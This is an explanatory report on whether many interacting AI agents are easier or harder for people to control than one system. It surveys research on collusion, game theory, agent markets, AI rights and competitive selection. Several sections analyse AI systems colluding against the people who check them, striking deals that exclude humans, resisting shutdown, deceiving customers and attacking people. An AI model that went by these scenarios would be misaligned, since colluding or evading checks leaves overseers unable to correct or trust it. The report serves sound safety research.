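# Multi-agent dynamics and the long-term control of advanced AI

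## What the question is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Multi-agent dynamics are the patterns of behaviour that arise when several AI systems act in the same environment and respond to one another. AI safety research developed around the simpler case of one person instructing one system, but AI systems increasingly work in teams and deal with systems that belong to other people. Researchers disagree about whether people would find it easier or harder to keep control in the long run if there were many interacting AI systems instead of one. Optimists expect rival systems to restrain one another, while pessimists expect rivalry to push people out of decisions, or the systems to cooperate against the people they serve.

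### Agents, principals and control

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or placing orders, rather than only answering questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, even if nobody designed them to interact. For example, two shops' pricing agents form a multi-agent system if they react to each other's prices. A swarm is a large group of agents that coordinate with little or no central direction.

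In this report, control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the word more narrowly, for the ability to retain or regain hold of a situation, especially when people cannot understand a system or instruct it in the normal way. Their clearest example is shutting a system down. They observe that owners can safely switch off nearly all present-day machines, but that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are much harder to stop. A population of agents belonging to thousands of principals resembles the internet in this respect.

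Alignment, in the broad sense, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people in general want. In the narrow sense, it is the degree to which the system pursues what its own principals want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), uses the narrow sense and warns that several agents, each acting on the values and preferences of its own principal, can still cause a disaster together. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let the people in charge correct it or shut it down. An agent with a flawed goal can be corrigible if it stops when told to. An agent with a good goal may not be, because stopping would leave its work undone.

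Neither property automatically carries over from the members to the group. This is the problem of composition. Suppose every agent in a team stops on request but also picks up work a teammate has dropped. A principal who stops one agent then finds another doing the same job. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the tests that developers use, claims more generally that nobody can predict collusion or cascading failures from tests of single agents. That may be too strong, but a test of one agent plainly doesn't settle whether a group will fail in these ways.

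### Three settings under one name

Discussions of "many AI systems" tend to conflate three settings, and people could keep control in one while losing it in another.

Sometimes a single principal runs many copies of a model on the same job. Copying software takes little effort, so this is the easiest kind of multi-agent system to build, and the principal has the authority to shut it all down. But the principal may not be able to follow what a thousand agents are doing. There is also a risk of correlated failure, where many agents make the same mistake or misbehave in the same way at once because they share a model, training or environment.

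The problem changes when agents serve different principals. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine agents for a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a commercial haulier negotiating over airspace, routes and supplies in the days after an earthquake. All of them want aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the haulier wants to keep costs down. Each principal can switch off its own agent, but none can correct the overall agreement, and aligning each agent better with its principal would not remove the conflict.

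When developers or states are rivals, the competition is between people and organisations, and their AI systems need not communicate with each other. Each developer could slow down or keep a human check on its systems, but each has reason to fear that the others will not. Competitive pressure is the tendency of such rivalry to reward whatever helps a competitor win, including less safe or less honest behaviour.

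Critch and Krueger sort cases by the number of stakeholders and AI systems involved, from "single/single" delegation (one stakeholder, one system) to "multi/multi" (many of each). They argue that single/single delegation to a powerful system would not last long, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share in controlling the system, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and competing groups would build their own systems. The thesis is a claim about incentives, and a first owner with a large enough lead might still shut everyone else out.

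### One power or several

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, so the number of agents is separate from the number of powers. For example, a company whose million agents ran the world economy unchallenged would be one power.

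According to Bostrom, a singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, most importantly dangerous arms races. The drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When there are several powers, competitors can overtake a state that ruins itself, and some of its people can leave. Neither is possible under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

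This led to the contrast, borrowed from international relations, between a unipolar world, in which one AI system or its owner dominates, and a multipolar world, in which several hold comparable power. According to an EA Forum entry (2021), "multipolar" strictly means more than two centres of power, though some writers use it for any number above one. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* applies the term more loosely, to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would include a future where AI systems remain modest tools. The definition matters when assessing claims that multipolar worlds are safer, such as the one in the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, because safety would mean very different things in a world of modest tools and a world of evenly matched superintelligences.

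### Why agents that could both gain may fail to cooperate

Agents cooperate when they act together to get better outcomes for themselves than they would by acting alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, explains why cooperation can fail even when everyone sees the benefit. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Here, the players are two developers, A and B. A developer cooperates by holding back its product for safety tests and defects by skipping the tests and releasing first. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

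| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. When both developers defect, each gets 1, and one that switches alone drops to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) points out that better information would not help, since both sides already know everything about the game, and that talking would not help either.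 A binding promise of the form "I cooperate if and only if you do" would help. Software might make such promises easier to keep than they are among people, for instance through contracts that execute automatically.

A and B can also sustain cooperation if they expect to meet again. Each can copy the other's last move, a rule known as tit-for-tat, so that defecting gains a player 2 in one round but leads to a loss in the next. With these payoffs, if both players follow tit-for-tat, neither gains by deviating as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three.

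Cooperation can also do harm. If A and B in the table are the only two sellers in a town, cooperating could mean keeping prices high and defecting could mean undercutting. With the same payoffs, the outcome 3, 3 is now a cartel, and the table leaves out the customers who pay the higher prices. Repeated dealings, good memory and credible promises would get the two developers out of their race, but they would sustain the sellers' cartel just as well. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms third parties or defeats the purpose of the people who deployed them. It bears directly on control because many proposals for safe AI use one system to check another, and a checking agent that has learned to collude with the agent it checks gives their principal no protection.

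### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify the ways groups of agents go wrong by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with compatible goals to act together successfully. The survey illustrates this with an experiment in which one language model was trained on American driving conventions, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. Each model followed a good rule, but when the two were paired in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

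Conflict, in the narrow sense, occurs when agents harm one another because their goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly to include any case of differing goals where some agent could have done better without making the others worse off. By that definition, the two developers who skip their safety tests are in conflict, though neither attacks the other. The remaining failure is collusion, where the agents cooperate and people would rather they did not. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but conflict and collusion may get worse.

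Behind these failures the survey lists seven risk factors, which can operate whatever the agents want:

- information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, as the seller of a used car does;
- network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour undesirable behaviour;
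- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another enter feedback loops;
- commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss mutual gains, while believable threats make extortion possible;
- emergent agency: a collection of agents has goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security: connections between agents open the way to new kinds of attack.

The factors overlap, and the authors do not regard the list as complete. They also say they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so the list's length is not evidence that many systems are worse than one. Much of the list was a forecast; the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the survey, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

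### Agent teams at the end of 2026

Since then, using groups of agents for large tasks has become common, and the groups have grown. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had 100,000 lines and cost about $20,000 to write. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days.

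Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. The team received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and the agents divided the work among themselves through a shared database. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

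This is the setting of one principal with many copies, and a very favourable case of it, since a computer can check whether the proof is right. Even so, Martin and colleagues recall that early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform that recorded which statements still needed proof solved the problem. The experiment has little bearing on agents with different principals, because their difficulties do not come from losing track of a common plan.

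### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can use a taxonomy to decide what to look for. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), who have written one themselves, object in *Agentic Microphysics* that a taxonomy cannot establish which rules of interaction are enough to produce a given harm, or whether the harm appears only in groups above a certain size. Other kinds of evidence are needed for that, and they answer different questions.

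Formal models show what follows if agents have certain goals and options, but not whether real agents have them. Laboratory experiments can identify causes, because an experimenter can change one feature at a time, such as what the agents remember, whose messages they see or how hard they have to compete, and observe whether the group's behaviour changes. Market data can show whether prices rose after firms handed pricing to algorithms, though other things in the economy were changing at the same time. Tests in which AI systems judge one another measure how reliably one system catches another's faults. Reports from live systems, such as those about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, show that something can happen outside the laboratory, but seldom how often or why.

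Pierucci and colleagues propose combining experiments with observation. Researchers would first produce the effect under known conditions in an artificial environment, then compare it with data from deployed systems. If the two disagree, either the experiment left out something important or the pattern in the deployed systems had another cause.

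## Arguments that many AI systems are easier to control than one

If a single AI system is going to shape the future, its makers have to give it the right goals on the first attempt. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, doubts that they could, since people have never settled their disagreements about values. Supporters of having many systems hope to avoid relying on a single attempt. They disagree about whether the systems would be kept in check by the way people divide up the work, by the power of rival systems, or by markets and courts.

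### Keeping systems from colluding

Having one AI system check another is no protection if the two collude, and sceptics expect very intelligent systems to do so. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can prevent this:

1. Collusion becomes harder as it requires more participants, as the participants differ more, and as they have fewer ways to communicate.
2. Developers can choose these conditions, and often have practical reasons to choose the ones that hinder collusion.
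3. So people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any of its members.

The practical reasons in the second premise are familiar from ordinary engineering. Developers want several competing proposals, critics who look for errors in them, and fixed models that take each question afresh. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, extends this to whole projects, in which some models compete to draft plans and others to find problems. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out its steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

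Drexler names six conditions that disrupt collusion. Teams made of copies of one model meet only some of them.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Copies of one model today |
|---|---|
| Many actors | Met in number, but copies may all act alike |
| One defector is enough to ruin the plan | Depends on the design: it holds if any reviewer can alert people directly |
| Actors with different histories and opposed objectives | Mostly unmet: different instructions give copies different roles, but their training is the same |
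| Limited communication | Developers can impose it, but teams often share files or a database |
| One-off decisions that others cannot easily observe | Met by a copy that answers one question and then starts afresh, unmet by agents on a long project |
| No shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Partly met: copies have the same background knowledge, but need not see one another's instructions |

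The most serious gap is the lack of diversity. Suppose 20 reviewers check a plan with a hidden flaw, each has a 90% chance of staying silent about it, and one report is enough to stop the plan. If the reviewers decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If they are copies that always respond alike, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single reviewer. The copies could all stay silent because they share a blind spot, even if they aren't plotting anything.

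Still, copies of an agent are not automatically allies. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses a model that cooperated after finding a reason that doing so would help with its own task. Goedecke infers that current models do not cooperate by default or treat other copies' tasks as their own, though this is thin evidence.

The second premise is weaker for agents than for the systems Drexler had in mind. His original argument is about "oracles", which only answer questions and can do so without memory or contact with their peers. Agents on a long project usually need both. For example, the 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem divided the work through a shared database. Developers who cut such links would make their agents less useful. Drexler's argument does refute the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it gives little assurance about teams of agents whose developers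 did not prioritize preventing it.

### Rivals as a check on power

Another argument relies on rivalry instead of careful design. As long as several systems are about equally strong, none can take over, because the others are able to stop it and have reason to, since they would also lose out. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

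The writer Ramez Naam draws on history to defend a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have proved resilient and done most for their people's freedom and well-being, while some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power. Because fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, he puts the burden of proof on those who want a single system. A reader replied that diversity is not good in itself, giving the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The historical evidence also may not carry over to AI, because the competing powers in past plural societies were made up of people and needed people's labour, and neither need be true of AI systems.

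In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue from probability. They define artificial general intelligences (AGIs) as AI systems that have general abilities, plan strategically and seek power. Suppose one in ten AGIs turns out to be aligned with humanity. If a single AGI comes to dominate, there is a 10% chance that it will be on people's side, but if a large number share power, about a tenth of them will be, and people will have advocates among them.

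Building many AGIs makes it more likely that at least one is aligned only if they turn out well or badly independently of one another. If each of 20 independent AGIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88%. If all 20 come from the same training process, that chance could still be only 10%. The aligned AGIs, about a tenth of the total, must also be able to protect people from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that they could do so by forming coalitions, as small states do. They concede that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs, and that if such wars are likely enough, building a single AGI might be safer.

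There is also the question of whether a balance would form at all, since the first AGI might attack before any other was ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three quantities: the time A that the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, the time D that the second AGI needs to prepare a defence, and the lag L between them. The leader ends up alone if

A < L + D.

The time AGIs take to reach this level does not affect the result, provided it is the same for all of them. Suppose the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, with modest uncertainty about each. A single dominant AGI is then almost certain. If the average lag is instead 15 days and the attack time 30 days, with the defence time unchanged, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

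Nobody knows the real values, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacking will take less time than defending and less time than the lag. Either would be enough to leave one AGI in charge. Part of their reasoning comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw, and a defender who also finds one will probably have found a different one. They note that heavy investment may favour the defender, who can eventually fix most of the flaws. So two leading advocates of a multipolar world do not expect it to arise by default. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, which would help keep rivals close behind the leader.

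### Governing agents through markets and liability

People rely on institutions to protect them from others who are stronger and want different things. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes building similar institutions for AI agents. It suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that can do together what none can do alone. For example, an agent producing a financial report might have a second agent search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, then write up the results itself.

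They argue that the reasoning inside a single powerful system is opaque, while interactions between agents pass through channels that people can record, price and block. Regulating these interactions may therefore be easier than aligning a single system. They write that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a market in which an agent could take on a risky job only if its owner had registered it under an identity tied to a real person or company, it had a good enough reputation, and it put down a bond. A tamper-proof log would record its actions, and the agent would forfeit the bond if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if, say, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied. Agents that imposed costs on others would pay a tax, and insurers would charge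 riskier agents more. For harm that no single agent caused, the law could hold the group liable, as it does a company. Regulators would stop any one agent, owner or group from accumulating too much computing power.

Bonds show both the appeal and the limits of this approach. Ignoring other penalties, a bond deters misconduct if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If an agent expects to get caught one time in ten, its bond must be more than ten times what it could gain. Bonds may therefore deter fraud, but they can't deter a takeover, because an agent that succeeded would control whoever collects the bond.

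Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weak points. Agents could make more decisions than human reviewers can check, or manipulate the reviewers. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central enforcement machinery. Many of the measures have not yet been fully developed. The plan also relies on several layers of defence whose failures are mostly independent, but the agents may be copies of one base model. If the AI overseers are copies of it too, Drexler's problem with diversity also applies here.

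Someone would also have to build the market before the agents start trading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, classifies agent economies by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. It treats a spontaneous, open economy as the default, the kind regulators would find hardest to isolate. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes separating powers in agent economies, raises the problem that certifying every trader does not certify the market as a whole.

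### Making trade pay better than conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) extend the institutional argument by proposing that AI systems themselves should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*. They focus on moderately powerful AGIs, roughly human-level systems that could do great harm but might lose a war with humans.

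Under current law, AI systems are property. An owner has strong reason to delete or retrain a system with the wrong goals, and the system has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

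A treaty would not help, since no court would be left to punish the side that broke it. Nor would a right not to be shut down, because it benefits AIs only at people's expense and people could later take it back. Contracts are different because both parties gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades the total exceeds the 5,000 that an attack would bring. The game then looks like this, with people's payoff first:

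| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

With these rights in place, peace is an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine them or bar them from certain business. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, because these could let AIs quickly or secretly become too powerful for the arrangement to hold.

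The numbers are illustrative, but the argument works only if the AIs expect trade to continue for a long time. With these payoffs, trade beats an attack only if the risk that each trade will be the last stays below 6 in 10,000. The model also fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000, however late the attack comes. If an attacker could keep its earlier profits, peace would require the AIs to expect at least 1,667 more trades at every moment, and an AI that foresaw the end of trade would have reason to attack before then.

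People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a party better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others so it can focus on its most valuable task. An AI might maintain servers better than any technician and still pay technicians to do it, because its computing time is worth more elsewhere. The argument fails if the AI lacks something that people need to live, such as energy. It also fails if the AI is so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing and has no use for human work. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference in that case.

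Their model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". They think this may be realistic, since the first AGI could consist of millions of copies that share one goal. In this two-player game, an AI that destroys humanity gives up all future trade. If there were several independent AIs, it could still trade with the others and would lose only what humans would have supplied.

### The objection that AIs would bargain without people

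Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, raises the main objection to all these arguments. He holds that creating many equally powerful AGIs with different goals would not be enough for people to survive. According to Bayesian Investor's summary, one of his concerns is that the AGIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. They might respect checks and balances among themselves but still treat people as an unchecked government would.

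Two AIs could agree to leave people with nothing even if they neither hate humanity nor share a purpose. Salib and Goldstein illustrate why wars are wasteful with an example in which fighting destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from war, so any deal that gives it more is better. If both sides are AIs, they can split everything equally, get 50% each and leave nothing for people. People receive a share only if one of the AIs wants them to have it, or if excluding them would make the AIs worse off.

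AIs with different goals could still make such a deal. An AI that wants to fill the world with factories and one that wants to fill it with telescopes would each rather have half the world than be switched off. Only directly opposed goals, where every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, remove the incentive to bargain. Very capable AIs might also be better than people at making promises credible, for instance by reading each other's code. People could not inspect the AIs in the same way, or offer the same proof of their own intentions, so they might be unable to join the agreement.

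One human precedent is the European powers of the 1880s, which watched and checked one another closely but still agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without consulting the people who lived there.

If this is right, incentives to inform on other systems may not work either. A designer who sets them up assumes that systems more intelligent than the designer will not find a deal that suits them all better. The objection is that having many AI systems is no substitute for aligning them, though it does not show that many misaligned systems are worse than one.

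### Replies

The AIs would have to reach their agreement, and Drexler's conditions aim to prevent that. Suppose successful collusion is worth 50 to each of the 20 reviewers and failure is worth nothing. A reviewer who thinks each of the other 19 has an independent 90% chance of staying silent should put the chance of success at about 13.5%, which makes silence worth about 7. The reviewer then does better by exposing the flaw for any reward above 7. If the reviewers are copies and know that they will all decide alike, silence always succeeds and the reward must exceed 50. The reply is therefore strong for systems that differ and cannot communicate, but weak for copies or for agents that can negotiate in private.

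A second reply is that some of the AIs may care about people. If even a tenth of them do, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, they can make human survival one of their terms in bargaining with the others, and the others may lose little by agreeing. Some alignment is still necessary, though less than with a single dominant system. The argument fails if all the AIs share the same flaw.

People can also deter attacks by keeping the ability to harm AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs far more than people. Even an unreliable off-switch would make an attack riskier. AI Prospects recommends using AI to plan defences, with some systems looking for ways to seize power and others for ways to stop them. These measures would work best while AIs still depend on people and have not far surpassed them.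 Yudkowsky's objection is about what happens after that, so the two sides are partly discussing different periods. A balance of power could be useful for some years without being a permanent solution.

### The empirical claims in dispute

Drexler's reviewers, the one-in-ten calculation and the layered defences of Tomašev and colleagues all depend on AI systems failing somewhat independently, so that when one errs or turns against people, others often will not. But developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so systems from different companies may share many faults. Researchers can measure how independent the systems are by checking how often different models make the same mistake and whether they report one another's misconduct.

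The sides also disagree about whether AI systems can make and keep agreements that people do not notice. It would help to know whether agents can coordinate while people observe them, and whether they keep promises when they would gain by breaking them. Even if today's models cannot do these things, more capable ones might.

The argument from rivalry depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, and on whether attack or defence is faster. Outsiders can partly see the size of the lead, though developers may hold back their strongest systems. Attack and defence times are harder to estimate because such attacks have never happened.

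Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires that AIs respond to penalties and profits roughly as companies do, and that people still have something worth buying. Falling wages for human work would be an early warning that the second condition may fail. So would chip factories and power stations that run without human staff, because people could then no longer threaten to withhold their labour.

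## Arguments that many AI systems are harder to control than one

Yudkowsky's objection depends on AI systems striking a deal that leaves people out. People could also lose control without such a deal, because competition may reward whoever hands the most decisions to machines, and faults that are rare in single agents may spread through a group. Some versions of this worry involve agents turning against their principals, but others apply even if every agent obeys.

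### Selection for selfish behaviour

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

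Selection does not require genes. It requires three conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI and adapt their agents accordingly.
2. Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers reuse code, training data and successful designs, and agents can imitate earlier agents.
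3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers choose the agents that work best, and competitors copy them.

Something similar happened with web browsers. Google's Chrome gained users as it added features, while Internet Explorer lost users even though some websites required it. Microsoft eventually replaced Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

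Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company orders its agent never to break the law and another orders its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, even if it rarely breaks the law. Deception can also be profitable, because a product that only appears useful may still sell. To save money, companies stop checking their agents' work after months without errors. Agents that make themselves hard to switch off then last longer, and once AI systems build their own successors, people have less say over what those successors are like.

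Small advantages in reproduction compound over generations. If 10% of agents are careless about the law and leave 10% more copies per generation than careful agents, they will be in the majority after 24 generations. Twenty-four human generations would take centuries, but Hendrycks imagines AI systems that eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

"Selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. It often includes an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a shorter restatement of the argument, applies the word even to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems. Showing that competition favours selfishness in this broad sense is much easier than showing that it favours agents that would resist shutdown.

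Developers can also do the selecting themselves. They choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and they can retrain the ones that misbehave. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to extend natural selection beyond biology, has room for both. In its full form it is

change in the average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / w̄

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of successors an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between an agent and its successors. If z is carelessness, the covariance is positive when careless agents leave more successors. Retraining careless agents makes the other term, an average over all agents, negative. In the example above, careless agents have a 10% advantage, so carelessness would decline if developers found and retrained more than one in eleven of them per generation.

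Developers can only retrain the agents they find, however. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes a hypothetical agent whose growing memory keeps pulling it away from its training. Its developers correct it repeatedly, but misalignment they can't detect remains and accumulates. With the same 10% advantage, an undetectable careless variant that starts as one agent in 1,000 would outnumber careful agents after 73 generations. Developers and customers therefore select for safety only to the extent that they can tell safe systems from those that just look safe.

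There may also be less variation than Hendrycks expects. Leading models cost so much to train that few organisations make them, and each organisation builds on its previous models. The first superintelligent systems may therefore resemble today's assistants more than designs selected by open competition among all possible ones. But human choices would matter less if AI systems designed their successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects that process to differ radically from biological evolution, where mutations are random, because the traits of later AIs would depend on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants.

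Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He suggests remedies such as designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. Unprecedented global coordination could also weaken the competition that drives selection.

### Failure without a culprit

Andrew Critch, co-author of *ARCHES*, offers a story in which it is hard to say which agent is to blame. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls it the Production Web:

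1. Software companies sell assistants that automate management, and firms that don't use them fall behind.
2. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they need nothing from outside firms.
3. They replace their workers, with generous payments, and make deals too quickly for banks and regulators to follow.
4. Because their goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can show a court that they do harm. Even their boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them.
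5. When people finally become certain that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to laxer ones until they loosen their own. Each version ends the same way, because competitive pressure to produce more pushes the world in the same direction no matter who takes each step.

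Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Likewise, aligning or shutting down one company in the Production Web would leave a gap for another to fill. In addition to aligning individual systems, Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and give rivals better ways to cooperate.

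Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the post that the AI systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned AI chief executive, he argued, would tell its board where events were heading and ask for help avoiding an outcome nobody wanted. One that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Christiano also asked why shareholders would lose their profits, since an aligned firm could automate just as fully and compete just as hard, then spend the proceeds as its owners wished.

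Looking after people costs money, so a firm that spends less on them can invest more. Christiano thinks the resulting advantage is tiny. He estimates that if the average investor saves 99% of income, an investor who saves only 95% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the people in this example would be vastly richer than at the start.

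Critch answered that boards themselves would give up supervision. Approving every deal within a day is fast for a human board, but a rival whose agents closed one deal a minute would complete 1,440 in that time. So the board tells its AI executive to stop checking in. The executive may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but it obeys. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may hinder an agreement. Small departures from what people want also compound over many decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

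Another participant in the discussion doubted that governments would let this happen. A few of them control much of the world economy, can coerce companies and have so far avoided nuclear war. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that the race was about to kill them too. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 gave a personal estimate of at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system.

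Much of the disagreement is about how much effort it takes to stay in charge. A board can keep control of the profits and the power to stop the firm without approving every deal. If an occasional review is enough, competition gives little reason to drop it. If reviews take weeks because people can no longer follow what the agents do, Critch's story becomes more plausible.

War leaves people less time to react. In Critch's "flash war", two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. A false alarm starts the war even if people must approve the response, because they rely on the same faulty warning. An aligned AI adviser could point out the danger in advance, but its principal would have to listen, and leaders often ignore good advice from people.

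### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from companies to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose their influence through incremental AI development, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system.

Institutions serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Employers need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and mistreating them risks strikes or revolts. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. AI systems could take over these roles one at a time, usually because they do the job better or more cheaply, and each replacement would remove a reason for institutions to pay attention to what people want.

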